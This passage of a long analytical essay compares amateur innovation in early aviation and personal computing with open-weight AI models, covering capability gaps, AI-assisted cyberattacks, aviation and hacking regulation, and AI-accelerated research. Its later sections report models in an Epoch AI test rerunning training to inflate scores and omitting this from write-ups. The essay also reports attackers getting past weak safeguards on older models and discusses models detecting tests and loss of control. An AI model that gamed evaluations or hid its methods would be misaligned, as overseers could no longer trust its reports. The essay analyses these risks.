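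All these estimates compare only public models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that those companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between what a hobbyist can download and what a leading company can use is therefore larger than three months.

### Who pays to train open-weight models

A lag of three months does not show that meek developers are catching up, because the companies that trained these models have large budgets, though much smaller than the leaders'. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Diminishing returns probably help companies like MiniMax and Zhipu. By the "Meek Models" formula, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁷ has a loss only about 0.03 higher.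 The formula gives a much larger gap for a hobbyist who can afford only 10²⁰ operations.

Developers have several reasons to give the results away. Moonshot can still sell access to its models, as a researcher quoted by Scientific American points out, and most customers cannot run a model of that size themselves. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) also lists Nvidia's motive, which is to increase demand for its main product. Amazon may share this motive, since it rents out the kind of data centres that Ergo runs on. The Chinese government also supports open-weight models, but it is uncertain whether their developers' business strategies are viable in the long term, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

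Davis (2026), in *Will the AI revolution be democratized?*, hopes that AI can follow the example of Linux, the free operating system that mostly volunteers wrote and that now runs most web servers. But volunteer programmers can't donate a data centre the way they donate an evening's work. Davis acknowledges that even Anthropic and OpenAI depend on big technology companies for capital and computing. Davis's most promising example, the Swiss model Apertus, relied on a public supercomputer. Governments could pay for more such models, as they once paid for NACA's wind tunnels, though keeping up with the most advanced models would cost far more than NACA did.

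### Are open weights like the Altair's chip?

Hobbyists can build an assistant like OpenClaw around open weights much as Ed Roberts built the Altair around Intel's chip. Weights are better than a chip in that they cost almost nothing to copy and anyone with enough hardware can change them.

The comparison with early personal computers works best for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. An individual can own and modify these powerful parts at home, as hobbyists did with the Altair. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more like a minicomputer, because although anyone may download it, a hobbyist will normally rent time on somebody else's machine to run it. Better chips and smaller models could let hobbyists run something as capable at home, but more advanced models will exist by then. Roberts, who designed the Altair, could by contrast buy Intel's newest processor when it came out.

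The supply of open weights is also less secure than the supply of chips was. Intel earned money from every 8080 it sold, so it had a reason to make more. A company that gives away weights earns nothing from each download and can keep its next model closed if its strategy changes. Some licences restrict successful users. According to Lambert, the licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million. Apple's annual revenue passed that level in its third year of sales.

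Ahn's forecast is therefore plausible for running and adapting models, especially for tasks that a slightly older model can do well. But it gives little reason to expect hobbyists to train frontier models. They will probably still depend on a few organisations that can afford to train models and choose to give them away.

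## Accidents, misuse and regulation when access is cheap

A criminal can download an AI model's open weights as easily as a hobbyist can. Cheap airplanes and computers also let people hurt themselves and others. The United States began to license pilots in 1927, 23 years after the Wrights' first powered flight, but it has never required a licence to own or program a computer.

### Deaths in early airplanes

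On 17 September 1908, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge became the first person to die in an airplane crash. He was Orville Wright's passenger in a demonstration for the US Army when a propeller broke and the airplane hit the ground nose first. Wright spent almost two months in hospital.

Smithsonian magazine's *After Thomas Selfridge* describes the next few deaths, and some of the victims were nearly amateurs. Antonio Fernández Santillana, a tailor in Nice, built a biplane resembling the Wrights', and its engine exploded at 1,000 feet in December 1909. A newspaper partly blamed the pilot, who had ignored his mechanic and tied up a defective part with twine. Charles Wachter, a mechanic, had been flying for only two months when he died at an air meet in July 1910.

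Factory-built airplanes killed experienced pilots too. Léon Delagrange, one of the best-known fliers in Europe, died in January 1910 when the wings of his Blériot monoplane collapsed in a turn. Hubert Le Blon died that April after the same kind of failure, and Blériot's company took another two years to correct the design.

A 1911 article, reprinted in the Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself*, counts 102 aviation deaths in Europe and the United States since 1908, 64 of them in the first ten months of 1911. *Death Levies Heavy Toll*, a newspaper report probably from April 1914, puts the worldwide total at 462. The number of people who flew was also rising fast, so these counts do not show that flying was becoming more dangerous. They are also unreliable. European publications repeatedly listed the American pilot Henry Walden among the dead, but he lived until 1964.

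By 1914, many of the people killed in flying accidents were military officers rather than hobbyists, including at least 14 of the 38 who died in the first quarter of that year.

Most people killed in early flying accidents had chosen to fly, but bystanders were also at some risk. In May 1911 a monoplane in the Paris–Madrid race came down among a group of officials and killed the French war minister, Maurice Berteaux.

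### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

According to the Federal Aviation Administration (2012), aviation industry leaders asked for regulation because they believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify the airworthiness of aircraft and their major parts, and investigate accidents. The secretary also had to set traffic rules and maintain navigation aids, so the industry received services as well as obligations.

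William MacCracken, the official in charge of aeronautics, received the first licence in April 1927. He had offered it to Orville Wright without a fee or an examination. According to the FAA, Wright declined because he no longer flew and did not think he needed a licence to prove he had been first.

Licences and certificates did not make flying safe at once. Congressional Digest's *Aviation Safety* reports that airlines' rate of fatal crashes per mile remained high after the act, with pilot error and bad weather among the main causes. The rate later fell steadily as aircraft design, maintenance and navigation improved. Accident investigations probably contributed, because inspectors need to know why wings fold before they can refuse to certify airplanes with that weakness.

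### Lighter rules for people who build their own aircraft

Some amateurs avoided federal rules for years. Before the Second World War, people in Oregon could build and fly their own airplanes on a state licence. Smithsonian magazine describes them working in barns and taking off from pastures. After the war they feared that federal officials would end this. In 1947 George Bogardus flew a 65-horsepower homebuilt airplane from Oregon to Washington, D.C., to show that such machines deserved better treatment.

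Officials had just begun to relax their position. According to Chapter 105 of the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), the Civil Aeronautics Administration issued a temporary rule for homebuilt aircraft in March 1947. Bogardus had to fly his airplane for 50 hours before he took it across the country. He made the trip again in 1949 and 1951, and Google Arts & Culture credits his flights with helping to persuade the agency to adopt a permanent rule in 1952.

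Amateurs still build aircraft under a version of that rule. EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart* explains that amateurs must make 51 percent of the parts and do 51 percent of the assembly, for education or recreation. They can buy a kit for the rest. They do not have to prove the design meets the standards for factory-built airplanes. In return, they must test the aircraft away from crowded areas and may not carry paying passengers. The rules therefore let builders accept risks for themselves that an airline could not impose on its customers.

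Amateur-built aircraft are more dangerous than other small aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) found that they made up nearly 10 percent of the American general aviation fleet, which excludes airliners and military aircraft, but had about 15 percent of its accidents and 21 percent of its fatal accidents in 2011. An amateur-built aircraft was therefore about 2.4 times as likely as any other in the fleet to have a fatal accident that year (21/10 divided by 79/90). Amateur-built aircraft probably also flew less, in which case the difference per hour of flight was larger.

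The safety record of amateur-built aircraft has since improved. The EAA's figures, in Mammoth Times (2024), show 527 fatal accidents from 2005 to 2014 and 329 from 2015 to 2024, a fall of nearly 38 percent. General Aviation News (2026) reports 29 fatal accidents in the latest fiscal year. If there are still about 33,000 amateur-built aircraft, as there were in 2012, that is about one fatal accident a year for every 1,100 aircraft. The EAA has encouraged builders to take a second pilot on early test flights, and it publishes a guide for buyers of second-hand homebuilt aircraft. But the FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) shows that the fatal accident rate for all of general aviation also fell, from 0.83 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2017 to an estimated 0.68 in fiscal 2024, so measures aimed at amateurs cannot explain all of the improvement.

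### Hacking laws and the Morris worm

A home computer could do little harm until its owner connected it to a telephone line. In 1983 a group of young people in Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s after their area code, used home computers to break into dozens of larger computers, including ones at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. No federal law dealt specifically with hacking at the time. Congress passed a narrow law in 1984 and broadened it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

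The 1986 act made it a crime to enter certain computers without authorisation to commit fraud, or to alter data or lock out users if this caused at least $1,000 in losses. It covered computers that the federal government or banks used, and offences that involved computers in more than one state. It restricted what people could do to other people's computers, but not who could own a computer or write or sell programs. The closest equivalent to an airworthiness certificate was a federal limit on radio interference. Radio Shack dropped its original TRS-80 because of stricter interference rules that took effect in 1981.

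Amateurs had also begun to write programs that copied themselves. In 1982 Rich Skrenta, a 15-year-old in Pennsylvania, wrote one for the Apple II. It spread only through shared floppy disks and occasionally displayed a poem.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread over the Internet by itself. This worm used flaws in common network software and guessed weak passwords. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but an administrator could have blocked it by faking the answer, so Morris made it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That was far too often, and copies accumulated until many machines were too slow to use. The worm did not destroy any files.

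The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines. Morris's friend Paul Graham later wrote that this figure came from two guesses, that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected 10 percent of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found that about 2,000 machines were infected within 15 hours. The infected machines were university and laboratory computers, not home ones, and Morris was a trained programmer. The worm is therefore better evidence of the damage one person could do through a network than of the dangers of cheap personal computers.

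Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes within days. Later that month, the Defense Department's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents. A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 act, and in 1990 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. An appeal court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation, not that he meant to damage them.

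The government did not respond by licensing programmers. Licensing would have been hard with millions of personal computers already in use, and the repairs had not required it. Programmers could copy a fix as easily as the worm had copied itself, although each administrator still had to install it.

### How attackers used cheap models in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test defences, together with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The effects ranged from outages to the takeover of victims' systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking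 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

AI mainly made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The officials wrote that the weaknesses were already known, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen. The tools were easy to detect, though that may change. Johnson describes an attacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions to get into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent succeeded in 90 minutes. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers often used older models, whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

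The NCSC's report is good evidence that criminals use open weights, but it does not show how many attacks would have been impossible without them. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought illegal access to closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while Raschka puts the best open model about three months behind in general ability. The best open model Epoch AI scored, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 160 points on an index of cybersecurity tests, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

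The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. One test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got about as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model that did well in it might fail against a well-protected company. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held while open models had become more capable.

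For common attacks, price may matter more than a lag of a few months. AISI's long test runs cost about $85 each with Claude, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that did not get as far. One such attempt on each of 1,000 networks would cost about $85,000 with Claude and $1,190 with DeepSeek. An attacker who only needs to find a few careless victims might well prefer the weaker model.

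### Crashes, worms and released weights

An aircraft crash is a brief event that harms the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. Investigators can then look for the cause, and regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type because they know who owns them.

A computer worm keeps spreading without further effort by its author. If the number of infected machines doubled every 20 minutes, one machine would become 4,096 in four hours. But a worm relies on particular flaws and dies out once enough people have fixed them.

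Nobody can take back model weights once they are released, although the weights do nothing until someone runs them and so don't spread by themselves as a worm does. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a company that releases them gives up these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. OpenClaw's maintainers can correct a security fault in the next version, which most users have reason to install, but an attacker has no reason to replace an old model with a safer one. Fixing one flaw in the software under attack doesn't make the model harmless either, since an attacker can use it to search for others.

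Hacking laws still apply to people who attack with AI, but prosecutors first have to find the attackers, many of whom live abroad. Regulators also cannot inspect private copies of a model the way they inspect airplanes. Once a model's weights are public, the people who might be attacked have to provide most of the remaining protection themselves.

### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits that closed models cannot easily match. AISI mentions privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, assurance that the developer cannot change it later, and access to the weights, which some safety research requires. A hospital could use an open-weight model to check its own software for flaws without showing the code to anyone.

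Defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI to medicine, where a doctor who learns to treat poisoning also learns how to poison. A model must be able to find flaws in software to help repair them. If only a few companies had the best models, they could decide whose software got checked first. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* makes a broader political argument that strict controls on AI would concentrate power in the organisations that still had access to it.

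Restrictions on closed models may also achieve little once open ones catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made such restrictions pointless. That goes too far, because a six-month head start still helps defenders who use it to fix their systems.

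Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, thinks people exaggerated the danger of Mythos. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Lambert wrote in the autumn that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos and that little had changed since GLM-5.3's release. He argued that if Mythos had been open, attacks would have increased but society would have been more or less fine.

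A surge in serious software flaws followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could steal files from people who visited it in Firefox, but a real attacker would also have had to get people to visit it.

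The NCSC's evidence mostly supports Lambert, since it describes more attacks of existing kinds, not a new kind. But he was judging the effects of GLM-5.3 just over a month after its release, and criminals may take longer to learn how to use a model well.

### Harm that defenders cannot prevent in time

The case against open release is strongest where defenders are slower than attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Defenders cannot yet use it as freely because an attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks a machine by accident, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose access to patient records. Even ordinary repairs can cause trouble. Johnson reports that the rush to fix flaws found by AI appeared to be partly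 responsible for outages in the United States.

Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to work out how to attack users who had not yet received them. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Sharing work openly helped Chanute's correspondents and the speedrun's contestants improve on one another's designs, but in security it also gives attackers information before most users are protected.

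This problem may be temporary. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. Organisations that survive the attacks may end up with better software, so wide access could plausibly make computers safer in the long run, though this will not help organisations that cannot afford repairs.

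The same argument is much harder to make about biology. Developing a vaccine for a new disease takes far longer than fixing a program, and nobody can vaccinate a million people overnight, the way a software company can send a fix to a million machines. If a model could help someone cause an epidemic, giving the same model to every hospital would not protect most of the people at risk.

Safeguards on open models are weak in this area too. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the test requests about hacking or about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. These results show how easily people could get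 answers, but not whether the answers would enable anyone to cause an epidemic, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

The evidence on hacking therefore does not settle whether developers should release a model that is dangerous in biology. People can learn from a rise in cyberattacks and repair their systems, but they may not get a second chance with a pathogen. Developers can still test a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in November. Other developers could use such an interval to let outsiders test the model, give defenders time to prepare, and keep the weights private if the tests revealed a danger nobody could contain.

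## What the cases share and where they fail as guides to transformative AI

Early fliers who made a mistake mostly hurt themselves, but a model with public weights can harm people who have never used it. The table compares the cases on this and several other points that affect what amateurs can do. The cost of a Muon trial is the 2026 price of renting eight chips for 25 minutes.

| | Airplane, to 1908 | Personal computer, 1974–77 | Muon | OpenClaw | Open-weight models |
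|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Under $1,000 for all the Wrights' work, 1900–03 | $397 for a kit, nearly $2,400 for a working system | About $10 | A weekend's work, plus model fees | Under $2,500 for a card that can adapt a small model, vastly more to train a large one |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds per glide | Months to build, then immediate | 25 minutes | Minutes | Hours to adapt, weeks or months to train |
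| Parts from others | Published designs and wing data | Microprocessors and memory chips | Rented chips, published mathematics, other contestants' code | Language models and messaging apps | Chips and, for hobbyists, the weights |
| Sharing | Open until a product was near | Clubs and open circuit details, but some software for sale | Public code | Public code | Public weights, often private data and training code |
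| Who paid later | Governments, then airlines and passengers | Investors, then business customers | AI companies | Sponsors and maintainers' employers | Companies, from the start |
| Who bears failure | Mostly pilots | Buyers and small manufacturers | Contestants, who lose time | Users, through their files and accounts | Often the targets of attackers |

Individuals or very small firms did the original work in every case except the last. Companies trained the leading open-weight models, and hobbyists adapted them afterwards.

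### When amateurs could make a difference

Amateurs mattered where one person could afford a trial, repeat it often and quickly see whether it had worked. Suppose each trial has a 2 percent chance of producing a useful improvement. Someone with $1,000 can run 100 trials at $10 each and has an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a trial costs $500, the same money buys only two, and the chance falls to 4 percent.

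The small trial also has to be informative about the full-size product. A glider rolled and turned for much the same reasons as a powered airplane, and Muon's advantage was already visible in a tiny model. Small fusion devices don't meet this condition. Hobbyists have built fusors, which fuse hydrogen nuclei, at home for a few thousand dollars. But no fusor has come close to producing as much energy as it uses, and improving one does little to bring a fusion power station closer.

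Hobbyists and small firms usually need someone else to develop the hardest parts and make them available. The members of the Amateur Computer Society had skill and patience, but most never finished a computer because affordable chips barely existed. The Wrights are a partial exception because they had to build their own engine, though carmakers had already shown how light an engine could be.

Sharing helped in all five cases, but it was neither sufficient nor always necessary. The society's newsletter could not make memory cheaper, and the Wrights completed their airplane after they had become secretive. Who bears the consequences of an amateur's failure has little effect on whether the amateur can succeed, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether other people should let the amateur try.

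### Nuclear reactors, jet engines and mainframes

These conditions come from cases in which amateurs succeeded, so it is worth checking them against technologies that large organisations developed.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942, produced about half a watt. It still needed hundreds of tons of graphite and tens of tons of uranium, because a smaller pile would have lost too many neutrons to keep the reaction going, so no amateur could have started with a cheap version. A 1946 American law then made reactor fuel a government monopoly, and companies could own reactors only from 1954, and only with a licence. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957, used a design from the navy's reactor programme.

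The Chicago reactor was part of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, put the project's cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion when they were writing, around 2019. They note that the basic physics was public but the solutions to the engineering problems were secret, so an amateur could have read much of the science without being able to use it. Another difference they saw between AI and the bomb, that no AI project had funding on this scale, has since disappeared. By Epoch AI's estimate, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, the company would match the Manhattan Project's cost in about a year, even after adjusting for inflation.

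The jet engine is a less clear counterexample, because one person could conceive of it but testing it took an organisation's money. Mowery reports that the American military paid for the entire development of the first American jet engine, which General Electric based on a British design. But the British designer, Frank Whittle, had worked independently for nearly a decade after 1929 before his government gave him significant support. Whittle was an air force officer with engineering training and could develop the idea on paper, but his first engine did not run until 1937, after private investors had put up money. In Germany, Hans von Ohain worked with the aircraft manufacturer Heinkel, and the Air Ministry supported Herbert Wagner's work at Junkers. German industry and government had also funded the aerodynamic research that led to swept-back wings, which helped jet aircraft fly at high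 speed.

Large computers began in a similar way. The US Army paid more than $400,000 for ENIAC, an electronic computer with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945. This history also had an amateur of sorts, Konrad Zuse, an engineer in Berlin who built a mechanical computer in his parents' living room in the 1930s with money from family and friends. It never worked reliably. His third machine, completed in 1941, did work, but a German aeronautical research institute had helped pay for it.

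All three technologies lacked cheap trials, and the reactor and the mainframe also lacked parts that an amateur could buy. These conditions can change. Hobbyists became important to computing thirty years after ENIAC, once others had developed the microprocessor. Training a frontier model now resembles building a mainframe more than a reactor. A small language model works, and experiments on it can improve a large one, whereas a reactor below the minimum size does not run.

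### Choosing only the famous successes

People who cite the Wrights and the Homebrew Computer Club have chosen examples they already knew had succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs worked seriously on 1,000 technologies, that 10 of these became large industries, and that another 90 large industries began in companies or government laboratories. Someone who studies only the 10 successes will find amateurs at the start of every one. But in this example, only 1 percent of the technologies amateurs worked on became large industries, and only 10 percent of large industries began with amateurs. The real proportions are hard to establish, partly because hobbies that never become industries leave few records.

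The same error affects the choice of people. Most of the newcomers who patented aircraft designs between 1907 and 1910 filed one patent and disappeared from the records. John Blankenbaker sold only 44 Kenbak computers. Muon is famous because it worked in large models, and OpenClaw because it attracted users, but nobody writes histories of the many optimizers and weekend projects that failed.

Reactors, jet engines and mainframes are also famous, so adding them does not make the sample representative. They can refute the claim that every important technology starts with amateurs, but they cannot show how often one does. This selection bias is less of a problem for explaining how amateurs succeeded. Repeated gliding helped the Wrights learn control, regardless of the proportion of other inventors who failed, and their approach can be compared with Langley's two launches in the same years.

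### When AI speeds up AI research

Airplanes did not design their successors, and although computers have long helped engineers design better computers, people decided what to try. AI may take over some of those decisions too, and progress could then speed up in a way that neither history would suggest.

The most detailed evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many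 tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

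Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Octave Chanute circulated other people's results because he hoped to speed up work on flight. If the methods that improve AI fastest stay secret, hobbyists and small firms will have less to build on than the early aviators did.

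Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by treating a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its methods. If each used to contribute half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

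Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work nine times as fast to triple the rate of improvement, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The required speed-up depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If researchers' time counted for three-quarters and experiments for one-quarter, working 4.3 times as fast would triple the rate.

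In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could do this kind of research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and were asked to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

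On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after accounting for the extra time. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models had probably encountered the paper in training but still did not fully solve the task, so having the right idea was not enough.

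METR and Epoch AI measured different things. Anthropic's researchers work alongside their models, choose the problems and notice when a result looks wrong, and the company has stronger models than the public ones Epoch AI tested. A model that cannot run a research project may still save researchers a great deal of time on one. However, to make a researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 percent of the work, even if it did its share instantly and the rest took as long as before. At 80 percent, the researcher would be only five times as fast. Either Anthropic's internal models are much better at judgement than the public ones, or judgement takes up little of its researchers' time, or Cotra's estimate is too high.

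Models still showed weak judgement in later tests by METR. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues assess public models on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, however, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling every four months.

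The same difference appears in smaller experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch", in which agents repeatedly adjust a training program. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not yet groundbreaking research. The improvements included new optimizer settings and even a different random seed, which affects a training run's result only by chance.

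People who expect AI to develop like older technologies can reasonably argue that research has bottlenecks too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence for self-improvement comes from narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Aircraft designers also got better tools, yet each new airliner cost more to develop because discovering how its parts interacted required expensive work. AI development could likewise run out of improvements that quick tests can find.

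That is a good objection to simply extending the recent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation uses about a year of data from one company. But aviation cannot show how long the bottlenecks in AI will last. Although the models did badly on Owen and Bye's test, Owen and Bye also found that recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. The supply of computing power for experiments is also growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions to AI capacity are rising about 2.5-fold a year.

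Faster AI research could help amateurs too, since anyone can use an agent to test ideas in the speedrun. But a company with a better private model and more chips can use both to develop its next model. In 1908 manufacturers could study and copy the Wrights' airplane, which could not itself help design a better one. If AI does most of the research, a company that leads in AI may also lead in AI research, which would make it harder for small developers to catch up.

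### Brooks's airplanes of 1910

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses the history of flight to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (c. 2020) compares AI research from 1956 to ballooning and gliding, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. It likens today's AI to the airplanes of 1910, which were dangerous but went on to change war, trade and travel. In this analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. Better airplanes will never get there, so people will have to invent something that works on different principles, like a rocket.

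Brooks admits that he held this belief before he found the analogy, but the analogy is still useful. It shows that a technology can improve for a century and transform the world without ever doing some particular thing. It also separates economic importance from human-level ability, which many AI forecasts combine.

Airplanes cannot reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air. The weakness of the comparison is that Brooks gives no equivalent reason why current methods cannot produce human-level AI. He says nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the remaining problem will be. It could be very hard, just as chemical rockets might not reach orbit from a planet twice the Earth's diameter and equally dense, where surface gravity would be twice as strong. But it could also be easy, so this uncertainty does not support his confidence that human-level AI will remain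 out of reach for a long time.

Another good objection, from a reader's comment below the essay, is that the space between the Earth and the Moon is mostly empty, whereas there may be many useful and interesting systems between current AI and human-level AI. Some of them could help to build the rest, and METR's evidence suggests that AI systems have started helping with AI research. AI also doesn't have to reach human level to be dangerous. By Brooks's own account, airplanes completely transformed war within four decades, though they couldn't reach the Moon.

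Rocketry also had an amateur phase. From 1930, members of a German society for space travel launched small liquid-fuelled rockets near Berlin, and in 1932 the army hired one member, Wernher von Braun. If AI needs a fundamentally new method, an outsider might discover it through cheap experiments, and an organisation with far more money might then take over its development.

### Systems that act against their makers' wishes

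AI developers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. This differs from a pilot losing control of an airplane, which has no goal of its own. The closest case in the history of personal computing is the Morris worm, which spread far faster than its author intended. But the worm could only repeat the methods Morris had given it, whereas a capable AI system might respond to an obstacle by trying something new.

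Epoch AI's test includes a mild example of a system working against its instructions. Owen and Bye report that both models, Fable 5 and Sol, made little progress and then repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their reasoning records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The reruns did little harm because people checked the results, and they are far less serious than a system preventing its developers from shutting it down.

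Reliable feedback was one of the conditions that helped amateurs, but advanced AI weakens it. The balances in the Wrights' wind tunnel could be inaccurate, but their readings did not depend on what the Wrights hoped to find. An AI system trained to earn high scores may learn to get them without achieving the result they are meant to measure. If it can also detect when it is being tested, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

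AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, objects to dismissing historical comparisons on such grounds. Whatever precedent a sceptic offers, someone can imagine an AI intelligent enough to escape it, so no evidence could count against the claim that AI is different. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about the causes of past events despite full archives, and that predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

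AgentMa is right that "AI is different" is not an argument until someone says what the difference is and what evidence would count against it. The claim about control can meet that standard, because researchers can measure how often models break rules, hide what they have done or interfere with supervision, and whether this becomes more or less common as models improve. If historians cannot agree on why past technologies developed as they did, the histories of those technologies are also a weak basis for reassurance.

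Brooks would probably answer worries about control by saying that people will stay involved. Most aircraft still have a pilot, and he expects humans to be part of AI applications for many decades. Pilots stayed partly because regulators required licences and passengers wanted someone in the cockpit. Users of AI agents often prefer to leave them unsupervised, because an agent saves more time when nobody has to watch it. Prime Intellect, for example, let models work on the speedrun for almost nine days. The history of flight suggests what human oversight requires, but it gives little reason to assume that people will insist on it with AI.

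### Errors that allow no second trial

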